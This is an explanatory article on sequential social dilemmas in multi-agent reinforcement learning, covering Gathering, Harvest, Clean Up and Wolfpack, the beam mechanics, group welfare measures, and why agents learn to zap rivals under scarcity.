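# Emergent aggression and punishment of cooperators in sequential social dilemmas

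## What are these games, and what does the beam do?

In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do it. Overfishing is the usual example. A *sequential social dilemma* turns this conflict into something like a video game, in which players move around a grid for hundreds of steps and collect apples for points. Players cooperate or defect through how they behave over many steps, rather than in a single move. Since 2017, researchers, many of them at DeepMind, have trained reinforcement-learning agents to play these games. The agents are programs that start out acting at random and gradually learn to repeat whatever earned them points.

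In many of these games, an agent can also fire a beam at another player. Depending on the game, a hit (a *zap*) takes the target out of play for a while or subtracts points from its score. Nobody tells the agents what the beam is for. An agent may learn to zap rivals because they can't eat apples while they are out of the game, which is *aggression*. Zapping players more readily when they harm the group is *norm-enforcing punishment*, and zapping them more readily when they help the group is *antisocial punishment*. An agent that aims badly or can't tell players apart may hit someone who broke no rule, which is *misdirected punishment*. All of these look the same on the screen, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the games reward.

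### Greed and fear

In the simplest social dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The game has four possible payoffs. Each player gets *R* (reward) if both cooperate and *P* (punishment) if both defect. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets *S* (the sucker's payoff) and the defector gets *T* (temptation). Despite its name, *P* does not involve one player punishing another.

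Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, took over a standard set of conditions under which such a game counts as a social dilemma:

1. $R > P$: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. $R > S$: a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector.
3. $2R > T + S$: the pair does better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns at exploiting each other.
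4. $T > R$, or $P > S$, or both.

The last condition is where the trouble comes from. $T > R$ is *greed*: against a cooperator, defecting pays more than cooperating. $P > S$ is *fear*: against a defector, cooperating pays less than defecting back. These are names for inequalities, and an agent needs no feelings to be subject to them. Three classic games cover the possible combinations, with payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use as illustrations:

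| Game | R | T | S | P | Greed? | Fear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |

In Chicken, a player who expects the other to defect should cooperate. In Stag Hunt, a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two sensible players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

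### From one choice to a thousand steps

Nobody conserves a fishery by pressing a button marked "cooperate". To get closer to the real thing, Leibo and colleagues moved the dilemma into a *partially observed Markov game*. At each time step the world is in some state: where the players stand, which apples are ripe. Each player sees only a window of the grid around itself and picks an action, such as stepping forward, turning or firing the beam. The joint action and some chance determine the next state, and every player receives its own reward. A *policy* is a player's rule for going from what it sees to what it does. Given the policies of all the players, written $\vec{\pi}$, player $i$'s long-term payoff from a starting state $s_0$ is

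$$V_i^{\vec{\pi}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s reward at step $t$, which depends on the state and all the players' actions at that step. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over everything random. The two-player games in the table are the special case with only one state, which both players can see.

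That formula does not distinguish cooperation from defection, so the 2017 definition does it by sorting policies. The experimenter picks a countable behaviour, such as how often a policy fires the beam, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold go into a cooperating set, policies above the upper one go into a defecting set, and the rest go into neither. Leibo and colleagues filled the sets with policies that agents had learned under different conditions. They drew policies from the two sets, played them against each other, and averaged the scores. Cooperator against cooperator gives an estimate of *R*, defector against defector gives *P*, and the mixed pairing gives *S* and *T*. The game, together with the two sets, is a sequential social dilemma if there are starting states from which these four numbers satisfy the conditions above.

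Whether a game is a social dilemma depends on both the game itself and how policies are sorted into cooperative and defecting ones, so "cooperator" may describe different conduct in different studies.

### Independent learners

The agents in the 2017 experiments learn by a method called Q-learning. An agent keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as it knows how afterwards. Suppose it takes the action, receives reward $r$, and finds itself in a new situation $s'$. It then corrects the estimate:

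$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the agent's error, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the value it had expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of this error each update corrects. Because the agents see raw pixels, there are too many possible situations to list in a table, so a neural network trained on the agent's stored recent experience computes $Q$ instead.

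A zap that brings no immediate reward can still acquire a high $Q$ value through the second term if the situations that follow it tend to be good. How much later rewards count depends on the discount factor, which was 0.99 by default in these experiments. At that value, an apple 25 steps away is worth about 0.78 of an apple now. At 0.9 it would be worth 0.07, and an agent would have very little reason to act for the sake of rewards that far away.

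An agent also has to try the beam before it can learn anything about it. Q-learners explore by acting at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise taking the action with the highest estimated value. In the experiments of Leibo's group, $\epsilon$ fell steadily from 1 to 0.1 over training, and there were eight actions, so an untrained agent fires on about one step in eight. A trained agent that has learned the beam is worthless still fires about once in 80 steps while $\epsilon$ stays at 0.1, so occasional zapping during training doesn't show that an agent has learned to zap.

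These agents are *independent learners* because each one runs this procedure alone, on its own reward, and treats the other players as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the others are learning too, so the usual mathematical guarantees for Q-learning no longer apply. Leibo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since they want to describe what such learners do, not prescribe what they should do. Independent learning does limit what punishment can be, because an agent never reasons that fining a greedy neighbour will make the neighbour behave better. Deterring someone can benefit the agent only if the gain appears in its own later rewards, soon and regularly enough for the update to pick it up.

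In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) train their agents with an actor-critic method instead of Q-learning. The method adjusts the policy directly and uses an estimate of future reward as a baseline. These agents are independent in the same sense.

### How to read a Schelling diagram

Four payoffs can't describe a game with five or twelve players, so researchers use a *Schelling diagram*, which the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973. The horizontal axis shows $k$, the number of the other $N-1$ players who cooperate. One curve, $C(k)$, gives a player's average payoff for cooperating, and another, $D(k)$, gives the average payoff for defecting.

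Hughes and colleagues restate the definition of a sequential social dilemma in these terms. Everyone cooperating must beat everyone defecting, so $C(N-1) > D(0)$. Cooperating among cooperators must beat cooperating alone, so $C(N-1) > C(0)$. And there must be fear, greed or both. Fear means that the defectors' curve is the higher one at the left end, where few others cooperate; greed means that it is the higher one at the right end. (The paper prints these last two conditions with the same index on both curves, which taken literally would compare a defector and a cooperator inside the same group. The diagrams themselves use the comparison given here.)

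With two players, each curve has just two points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the table, if the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4. The defectors' curve is above the cooperators' at both ends, so each player always does better by defecting, and the only stable outcome is at the far left, where nobody cooperates. But both curves rise to the right, so a player who cooperates makes the other better off. In Chicken, the curves cross, with cooperating better on the left and defecting better on the right, and groups tend to settle into a mixture. In Stag Hunt, the curves cross the other way, so it is stable for everyone to cooperate and also for nobody to.

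Many diagrams also have a line for the whole group's average payoff. If that line's peak is not at the stable outcome, self-interested players earn less on average than they could. The line can also reveal a weakness in the definition, whose conditions for larger groups have no counterpart to $2R > T + S$ and so allow the average to peak when some players defect. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies a stricter test, which a game fails if the group's total reward is highest with one player defecting.

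The axis doesn't count the same thing in every diagram. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) draw diagrams in which the two choices are using the beam and not using it. A player who never fires may still strip every tree on the map, so "non-tagger" there doesn't mean "cooperator". Hughes's group draws its curves for cooperators and defectors, which it creates by changing what agents can do or are rewarded for. In Harvest, the experimenters stop some agents from picking apples where few are left. In Clean Up, they remove some agents' ability to clean and encourage the rest with a small share in the group's reward. The definition was written for other kinds of agents, but Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, apply it to games played by large language models.

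### Gathering, Harvest and Clean Up

**Gathering** is a two-player game in which each apple is worth 1 point and reappears a fixed number of steps after someone eats it. The beam travels in a straight line, and a player who is hit twice leaves the game for a set period. The experimenters can vary how long apples take to reappear, which makes them scarce or plentiful, and how long a player is out, which changes how much a player loses in a conflict. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Players cooperate by leaving each other alone and defect by often trying to hit each other with the beam. Leibo and colleagues measure defection as the number of shots divided by the time both players were in the game.

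That choice makes Gathering awkward for studying punishment, because firing the beam is itself the defection. Apples always grow back, so eating them does no lasting damage, and the only thing a player could be punished for is shooting.

**Harvest** is a commons dilemma, in which players are tempted to take too much of a shared resource. An apple is again worth 1 point, but apples regrow in an empty spot only if there are uneaten apples nearby, and they regrow faster the more there are. Once a patch is bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. Players cooperate by holding back, especially where few apples are left, and defect by picking as fast as possible.

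Perolat and colleagues introduced the game, for groups of up to twelve agents, and several versions now go by its name. They differ widely in how fast apples regrow. With a single apple nearby, the probability that an apple regrows in an empty spot is 0.01 per step in the original, 0.005 in the version of Hughes and colleagues, and 0.001 in the version that Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the report on a large suite of such games. If the neighbouring apple survives, the average waits are 100, 200 and 1,000 steps. An agent that thins out a patch in the *Melting Pot 2.0* version has therefore more or less destroyed it.

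In **Clean Up**, apples grow in an orchard, and a river some distance away slowly fills with waste. The dirtier the river, the slower the apples grow, and beyond a certain level of waste they stop. Hughes and colleagues start every episode just past that level, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and it means leaving the orchard to the others. Players cooperate by cleaning the river and defect by staying in the orchard and relying on others to clean. This makes the game a public goods dilemma, in which players are tempted to contribute too little.

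The difference matters for punishment because a punisher has to recognise its target. Cooperators are easier to recognise in Clean Up, where they do something visible in a particular place, than in Harvest, where they leave a certain apple uneaten at a certain moment. From a few squares away, a cooperator in Harvest can look much like a player who hasn't reached the apple yet.

### Who loses what when the beam hits

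A *removal beam* doesn't change anyone's score, but the target can't collect apples while it is out, and the player who fires loses whatever it could have picked while chasing and aiming. In earlier laboratory experiments, people could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues deliberately used a time-out instead, arguing that it is more realistic because it affects what happens in the game as well as the scores.

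A *fining beam* returns to the older idea of subtracting points from the target, and the player who fires usually loses fewer points. In one variant, the player who fires gains points instead if the target carries a mark. This variant comes from the berry-foraging game in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), where eating a forbidden berry marks an agent by changing the colour that others see.

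| Beam | Game | Player who fires | Player who is hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Gathering (Leibo and colleagues) | no points, only time | no points; out for an adjustable period after two hits |
| Removal | Harvest (Perolat and colleagues) | no points, only time | no points; out for 25 steps after one hit |
| Fine | Harvest and Clean Up (Hughes and colleagues) | loses 1 for a hit, nothing for a miss | loses 50 |
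| Fine, unmarked target | Berry foraging (Köster and colleagues) | loses 20 | loses 35 |
| Fine, marked target | Berry foraging (Köster and colleagues) | gains 15 (a reward of 35 less the cost of 20) | loses 35 |

An apple is worth 1 point, so in Harvest and Clean Up the fine takes away the value of fifty apples from the player who is hit, while the shooter loses the value of one. A berry is worth 4 points, so in the foraging game the fine equals nearly nine berries, and a player who fires a wrongful shot loses the value of five.

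These beams reward different conduct. Removing a competitor leaves more apples for the remaining players, whether that competitor was greedy or cooperative. A fined player stays where it is and can keep eating. The player who fired loses a point and can recover it only if the fine changes the target's behavior, for instance by driving it away. In the marked-target variant, the gain is immediate and depends on whether the target is marked, so the environment supplies both the rule and a motive for enforcing it. In all the fining games, a hit also lowers the players' combined score, by 51 points in Harvest and Clean Up, by 55 when the target is an unmarked forager, and by 20 when the forager is marked.

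Versions of the same game can have different beams. The 2018 version of Clean Up has a fining beam, while the version that Agapiou and colleagues describe has a beam that removes a player for 50 steps. The beam in Allelopathic Harvest, another game in their collection, combines fining and removal. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. If the target is hit again within 50 steps, it is removed for 25 steps and loses 10 points.

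### Four ways to measure a group

A single learning agent's score is a fair summary of how it is doing. No single number does this for a group of agents with partly conflicting interests, so Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures. Let $R^i$ be the total reward of agent $i$ in an episode with $N$ agents and $T$ steps (not the $R$ that denotes the payoff for mutual cooperation).

*Efficiency* is how much the group collects, $U = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i R^i / T\right]$. The paper describes it as an average over players, but the formula divides by the length of the episode, $T$. This doesn't affect comparisons between groups of the same size over episodes of the same length.

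*Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' usual measure of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_{i} R^i}$$

$E$ is 1 if all agents collect the same amount. If one agent takes everything, it is $1/N$, or about 0.08 in a group of twelve. The formula assumes that scores are positive. Large fines can make some scores negative, and then $E$ can also be negative. For example, two agents with scores of 10 and −5 have an equality of −0.5.

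*Sustainability* is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that harvests evenly through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, while one that depletes the map early scores far less, regardless of how much it collected.

*Peace* is the average number of agents in play at any moment, meaning those who are not serving a time-out:

$$P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i \sum_t I(o_t^i)\right]}{T}$$

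where $I(o_t^i)$ is 1 if agent $i$ is out of the game at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. If each of twelve agents suffers one 25-step removal in 1,000 steps, peace is 11.7 out of a possible 12. The measure has no use in a game with a fining beam, where nobody ever leaves, and Hughes and colleagues drop it. Confusingly, they give the letter *P* to the amount of waste that agents clean up. Even with a removal beam, peace registers only how much time players spend out of the game. A group whose members remove nobody but the greediest harvesters gets the same score as one that removes the same number of players at random.

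## Why do agents learn to attack rivals when attacking earns no reward?

In Gathering, a player that shoots its rival can gain only some time alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues asked whether this was enough for agents to learn to shoot, and whether the answer depended on how scarce the apples were.

### The Gathering experiment

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples take to reappear and how long a removed player stays out. They trained pairs of agents under different combinations of these times for 40 million steps (40,000 episodes) and compared how often the agents fired.

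Agents fired more where apples were scarcer or rivals were removed for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

Early in training, an agent's random shots sometimes remove its rival, and the agent then has every apple to itself for a while. Q-learning gradually credits that gain to the shot, and then to the moves that lined it up. The shooter doesn't always have to chase its rival. One frame in the paper shows a player pointing its beam at the place where apples reappear while the other player walks towards it.

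Longer removals could raise the measured rate of firing somewhat even if the agents' policies stayed the same. As Leibo and colleagues describe the measure, it seems to include shots that a player fires while its rival is out, but the divisor excludes that time. An agent that fires on one step in ten throughout an episode would have a rate of 0.1 if its rival never left, but 0.2 if the rival were out half the time. This problem affects the comparison between scarce and plentiful apples less, because removal length is fixed there.

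### When does an attack pay?

A simple sum, offered as an illustration and not taken from the paper, shows why scarcity should matter. Suppose apples arrive at a rate of $s$ per step and one player can gather at most $c$ per step. Two peaceful players each get half the supply, or $c$ if that is less. An attacker spends $k$ steps aiming, during which it gathers nothing, and then has $N$ steps alone. Compared with staying peaceful, it gains

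$$G = N\left[\min(s,c) - \min(s/2,\,c)\right] - k\,\min(s/2,\,c)$$

Let $c = 1$, $N = 25$ and $k = 5$. If apples are scarce, with $s = 0.5$, a peaceful player gathers 0.25 apples per step and a lone player gathers 0.5. Removing the rival for 25 steps gains the attacker 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 apples. It forgoes 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 apples during the five steps it spends attacking, so its net gain is 5. If apples are plentiful, with $s = 2$, each player is already gathering as fast as it can. Removing the rival then gains the attacker nothing, and it loses the 5 apples it could have picked while attacking.

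A rival is worth removing only if it eats apples that the attacker could have eaten. Leibo and colleagues give the same reason for why agents stayed peaceful when apples were so abundant that they reappeared faster than one agent could collect them.

The sum also explains why agents fight more when the "conflict cost", Leibo and colleagues' term for the length of removal, is higher. A longer removal hurts the player who has to leave, but it gives the player who stays more time alone with the apples. At $s = 0.5$, a removal of 5 steps breaks even, one of 25 steps gains 5 apples, and one of 50 steps gains 11.25. Being shot also becomes worse as removals get longer, but holding fire doesn't protect an agent from a rival that shoots anyway, whereas shooting first does.

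At $s = 2$, by contrast, no removal is long enough to make an attack worthwhile. The calculation therefore predicts aggression when apples are scarce and removals are also long. This matches the caption of the paper's main figure, which describes aggressive policies in environments that combine the two conditions. The main text is less precise and attributes aggression to either condition.

The calculation fits the results less well when apples are scarce. With these numbers, the gain peaks at 10 apples when $s = 1$. It falls to zero at about $s = 1.67$ as apples become more plentiful, but it also shrinks as they become scarcer, to one apple at $s = 0.1$, because there is so little to win. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues published a graph alongside *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017) that shows aggressiveness rising with scarcity, with no such decline.

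There are at least two plausible reasons. A Q-learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, however narrow the margin, so a smaller gain from attacking need not make it fire less often. Apples also reappear intermittently, so a player waiting for the next one loses nothing by firing in the meantime, and the scarcer the apples, the more time it spends waiting.

The sum leaves out other things as well:

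- The rival may dodge, or shoot first.
- Apples that the attacker ignores while aiming may still be there afterwards, so aiming may cost less than the sum assumes.
- An apple starts its countdown only after someone eats it, so the supply depends on how fast the players eat.
- Later apples count for less than immediate ones.

It explains the direction of the effect, then, but it can't predict a firing rate.

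### Why most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas

To estimate the four payoffs for each combination of settings, Leibo and colleagues took cooperators from environments with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors from environments with scarce apples and long removals. Some combinations produced no social dilemma. The others usually produced a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed and fear.

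A player may attack out of greed, since removing a peaceful rival leaves it all the apples. It may also attack out of fear, because if the rival is going to shoot, it is better to shoot as well. Leibo and colleagues observe that two aggressive players typically end up taking turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

The illustration can be stretched to cover all four payoffs. Take a cycle of 30 steps, 5 for aiming and 25 for the removal. A peaceful player goes on gathering its usual share until the attacker removes it. Two attackers both spend the 5 steps aiming, one of them wins, and they take turns at winning. The average number of apples per cycle is then:

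| Supply | Both peaceful (R) | Attacker against peaceful player (T) | Peaceful player against attacker (S) | Both attack (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, $s = 0.5$ | 7.5 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Plentiful, $s = 2$ | 30 | 25 | 5 | 12.5 |

The scarce row is a Prisoner's Dilemma, though two attackers get only a little less than two peaceful players because between them they still eat nearly all the apples. The plentiful row is a Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by shooting at a peaceful rival but a player under attack still does better to shoot back. The firing rates include any shots fired in self-defence, so they may overstate how often agents attack peaceful rivals.

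One weakness of the estimated payoffs is that the two sets of policies may differ in more than aggressiveness. An agent trained with scarce apples has had little practice harvesting plentiful ones. If it scores badly in a rich environment, the reason may be poor foraging rather than time spent shooting.

### Wolfpack, and agents that learn differently

The same paper introduced a second game, Wolfpack, which has no beam. Two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When one of them touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are nearby. Leibo and colleagues explain the larger reward by saying that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

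Cooperating here means hunting together. The agents learned either to meet first and then look for the prey, or to find the prey and wait beside it for the other wolf. Defection is measured as 2 minus the average number of wolves per capture, so it is 0 if both wolves are present at every capture and 1 if every capture is solo. Larger group bonuses and larger capture distances led to more joint captures. The estimated payoffs included all three classic dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

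Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the environment, with these results:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more shooting | more lone hunting |
| Larger store of past experience | less shooting | less lone hunting |
| Larger neural network | more shooting | less lone hunting |

The discount factor affects attacks in Gathering as one would expect if agents shoot to get more apples later. In the illustration with scarce apples, the attack gains 5 apples if all apples count equally. With the default discount factor of 0.99, that gain is worth about 4.1 apples at the moment the attacker starts to aim. At 0.9 it is worth 0.3, and at 0.8 the attack is a loss. Leibo and colleagues found that even patient agents didn't learn to attack where apples were very plentiful, since attacking wouldn't have gained them more apples later.

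Patience encourages attacks in Gathering because the reward for attacking is delayed. The usual result is that patience helps cooperation. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), for example, Q-learners with reputations cooperate much more at higher discount factors. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes the same tendency in most of the language models it tests, which decide whether to help one another and spread gossip about those who don't. In those games the delayed reward is for cooperating, because a good reputation brings benefits later.

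Wolfpack is harder to explain this way. A wolf that waits for a partner delays its reward to get a larger one, so patient wolves should have cooperated more, but they cooperated less. Leibo and colleagues offer the delayed-reward explanation only for Gathering, and say only that it is likely.

An agent's network learns from a store of past experience, which held 100,000 steps by default, or about 100 episodes. A larger version held a million steps. Leibo and colleagues argue that a larger store gives an agent more experience of the other's behaviour. They suggest that in Gathering this helps with dodging more than with aiming, which makes attacking less worthwhile. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

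Another possible explanation is that a larger store also holds older experience, from when the other agent behaved differently. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, warn that such outdated data can confuse agents that learn together. An agent that is slow to notice changes in its rival's behavior might also be slow to learn to hit it. The 2017 experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a larger store holds both more data and older data.

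Leibo and colleagues describe only one schedule for random exploration, and the choice of schedule may matter too. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents on a grid to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours and found that cooperation collapsed as exploration increased. These agents shared one network, though, and the collapse was milder when they formed ten groups with a network each. The result may therefore be weak evidence about two independent learners in Gathering, who also need random shots to discover the beam's use.

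### Are smarter agents more aggressive?

News outlets reported the effect of network size in 2017. According to Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful*, more intelligent networks become aggressive faster when aggression is advantageous. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* likewise attributed the aggression to advanced neural networks. The paper had encouraged this interpretation by suggesting that the number of units in a network might be seen as the agent's cognitive capacity.

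The networks were tiny. The default had two hidden layers of 32 units each, or about 34,000 adjustable numbers if the layers are fully connected. Networks with more units can compute more complicated functions of what is on the screen, but that is far from intelligence in the everyday sense.

In Wolfpack, larger networks made agents more cooperative, which counts against the general claim. Quartz itself reported this further down in its article. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by which behaviour is harder to learn. A peaceful player in Gathering can collect apples and mostly ignore the other player, while an attacker has to track a moving target and line up a shot. In Wolfpack, a cooperator has to keep track of its partner, while a lone hunter can ignore it. In both games, larger networks led to more of the behaviour that required attention to the other player.

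This is a better reading than the headlines, but two results from two games don't establish it. Wolfpack also doesn't show that larger networks make agents more peaceful, because wolves can't attack each other and "defecting" only means catching the prey alone. A stricter test would be a game in which attacking is easy and getting along is hard, or a version of Gathering in which the beam aims automatically. If Leibo and colleagues are right, the large network's extra aggression should disappear once aiming takes no skill.

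Their explanation also does not easily account for one of their results. The larger network was more aggressive at every level of scarcity in the published graph, but the ability to aim should make no difference where apples are so plentiful that an attack gains nothing. Perhaps the graph doesn't extend that far. If it does, something else must explain why the larger network was more aggressive there.

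The comparison shows that payoffs alone don't determine what agents learn. Gathering and Wolfpack can both have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so they would look like the same game in an analysis of those four numbers alone. Such an analysis couldn't be used to predict that larger networks change behaviour in opposite directions in the two games. Agents learn to cooperate at the same time as they learn *how* to cooperate, and either cooperation or defection may be the harder skill.

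Later studies of more capable systems give the pessimistic reading some support. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that populations of AI agents overload a scarce shared resource more when the agents can learn from experience. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) finds that language models that reason before answering cooperate less than those that don't. Overusing a resource and refusing to share are selfish, but neither involves disabling a competitor.

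### Is "aggression" a fair word?

Loukides (2017) argued in *Artificial intelligence* that nobody should be surprised when an AI system fires lasers at its opponents in a game that allows it. In his view, the system fires because that is an efficient way to win, not because of fear, reflex or fun. He concluded that we learn nothing from the experiment.

The experiment shows which conditions lead agents to shoot. The beam was available in every version of the game, but agents used it much more in some versions than in others. Someone who wanted less shooting could change the supply of apples, or how long an agent stays out of the game after being hit, without taking the beam away.

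Leibo told Bloomberg, in an article TechCentral ran as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, that the agents had no short-term memory and so couldn't infer what the other agent intended. Without that memory, they also couldn't shoot a rival in retaliation for something it did ten steps earlier, unless some trace of it was still on the screen. Leibo and colleagues describe such agents as a model of habit, as opposed to conscious deliberation.

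That lack of memory makes "aggression" the more fitting word here, if it means disabling a competitor because doing so leads to more reward. A memoryless agent has little basis for singling out rivals that have behaved badly, so its shots can hardly be punishment. But "aggression" also suggests that the shooter started the fight, and the firing rate doesn't show who did. An agent that has learned to shoot whenever a rival comes into line may be exploiting a peaceful player or protecting itself from another shooter. Telling these apart would require pairing the trained agent with a rival that never fires and seeing whether the agent shoots.

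### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Other researchers have rebuilt Gathering, but mostly to address other questions. Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method in place of Q-learning and a single setting, in which apples returned after 40 steps and a player hit twice was out for 20 steps. They varied the agents' rewards but not the scarcity of apples. In one pair, each agent learned only from its own reward. In another, each agent's reward also included half of what the other earned. They then blended the two resulting policies in various proportions and played the blends against each other.

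With the other player's policy fixed, each player earned more by cooperating less, while the pair earned more in total when both cooperated. This confirms the Prisoner's Dilemma with a different learning method. It also supports the idea that agents shoot to get at the apples. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate how cooperative a player was, and in Gathering it relied mainly on how often the player fired its beam. So giving agents a stake in their rival's harvest mainly changed how often they fired, even though the supply of apples was the same.

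In a student project at ETH Zürich, *Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Ji, Qin and Lei (2023) rebuilt both Gathering and Wolfpack to test a planner that gives extra rewards for cooperation, and found that it didn't help. Their setup differs considerably from the 2017 one. In their Gathering, a single hit removes a player, there are at most three apples, and a player that eats nothing loses a little reward at every step. They note that cooperation tends to arise when apples are plentiful, but for Gathering they report only rewards, not how often the agents fired. Their agents also needed a memory to learn anything useful, unlike the 2017 agents.

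The evidence that scarcity affects shooting therefore still seems to come largely from the original experiment, and Leibo and colleagues don't state how many separate training runs they used for each data point. The logic is simple enough that a failure to replicate the result would be surprising. The exact shape of the curve and the effects of memory store and network size are less certain.

Some later work uses the name "Gathering" for a different game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) keeps the fixed timer for apples but has language models write the players' policies as programs. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) uses the name for a version of Perolat and colleagues' Harvest game. In that version, a player who removes a rival gets a larger share of the apples and also benefits because the apples the rival would have eaten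 help new ones grow.

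## Can attacking others protect a shared resource?

In Gathering, an attack only changes who gets the apples, because eaten apples always come back. In Harvest, players can permanently destroy the supply, so removing a player might leave more apples for everyone else. Perolat and colleagues trained groups of twelve independent Q-learners on Harvest to see how they would use a shared resource and a removal beam.

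The chance that an apple reappears in an empty spot depends on how many apples there are within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

An empty spot in a full patch therefore refills ten times as fast as one in a nearly bare patch. An agent with a map to itself does best by leaving some apples to seed new ones, and an agent trained alone on a small map learned to harvest it almost as well as possible. In a group of twelve, an agent that leaves an apple may lose it to another.

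### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents at first moved at random and ate whatever apples they ran into, slowly enough for the apples to keep regrowing. The group's efficiency was near its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches. They also learned to stop firing, because removing a rival gained them nothing while apples were abundant, so peace rose.

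From about episode 900, the agents harvested well enough to deplete the map's apples, and efficiency and sustainability dropped sharply. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as when its members acted at random. In a video of this phase, the agents eat the last apple about 500 steps into the episode.

The recovery began at about episode 1,500, when agents discovered that if apples were very scarce, they could zap a rival and eat the apples it would have taken. They gradually learned to zap when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climbed back. After thousands of episodes, both were slightly above their levels at the start of training, when the agents had not yet learned to play.

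Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to having fewer agents in play. A zapped agent is removed for 25 steps and eats nothing, so frequent zapping gives the apples time to regrow. Agents they trained without the beam often stripped the map before the episode ended, and their final sustainability was considerably lower. The beam therefore helped, but this comparison can't show whether it did so by keeping agents out of the game or away from certain patches.

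### How fewer players can harvest more

A simple model of a fishery, offered as an illustration and not taken from the paper, shows how large the effect of numbers alone could be. Let $x$ be the share of spots that have an apple. Apples regrow at a rate of $g\,x(1-x)$, which is low when there are few apples to seed new ones and also when there are few empty spots left. Each of the $m$ players in the game picks $hx$ apples per step, because apples are easier to find when there are more of them. The stock settles where regrowth equals picking, at $x = 1 - mh/g$, and the group's total harvest per step is then

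$$H = mh\left(1 - \frac{mh}{g}\right)$$

Suppose $h = g/12$, so that twelve players are just enough to strip the map. With all twelve in play, the harvest eventually falls to zero. With nine in play it is $0.19g$, and with six it reaches its maximum of $0.25g$. Keeping an average of three players out takes a lot of shooting, because each of the twelve has to spend a quarter of the episode out of the game, which requires ten hits per player in 1,000 steps. But it gives the group three quarters of the largest possible harvest, even though the remaining players pick as greedily as before.

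### One armed agent

Perolat and colleagues also asked whether an agent would use the beam to keep others out of part of the map. In theory, it has a reason to. Agapiou and colleagues point out that a lone harvester has no incentive to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of an episode. When others are around, it does, because one of them may take the apple first. An agent that can keep the others away is back in the lone harvester's position.

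The experimenters gave a beam to only one of the twelve agents so that it would have a chance to exclude the others. The armed agent learned to control a territory and drive the others out of it. It moved around a smaller part of the map than the unarmed agents and collected more apples. The unarmed agents generally stripped the rest of the map, while the armed agent usually kept a healthy stock of apples in its own area.

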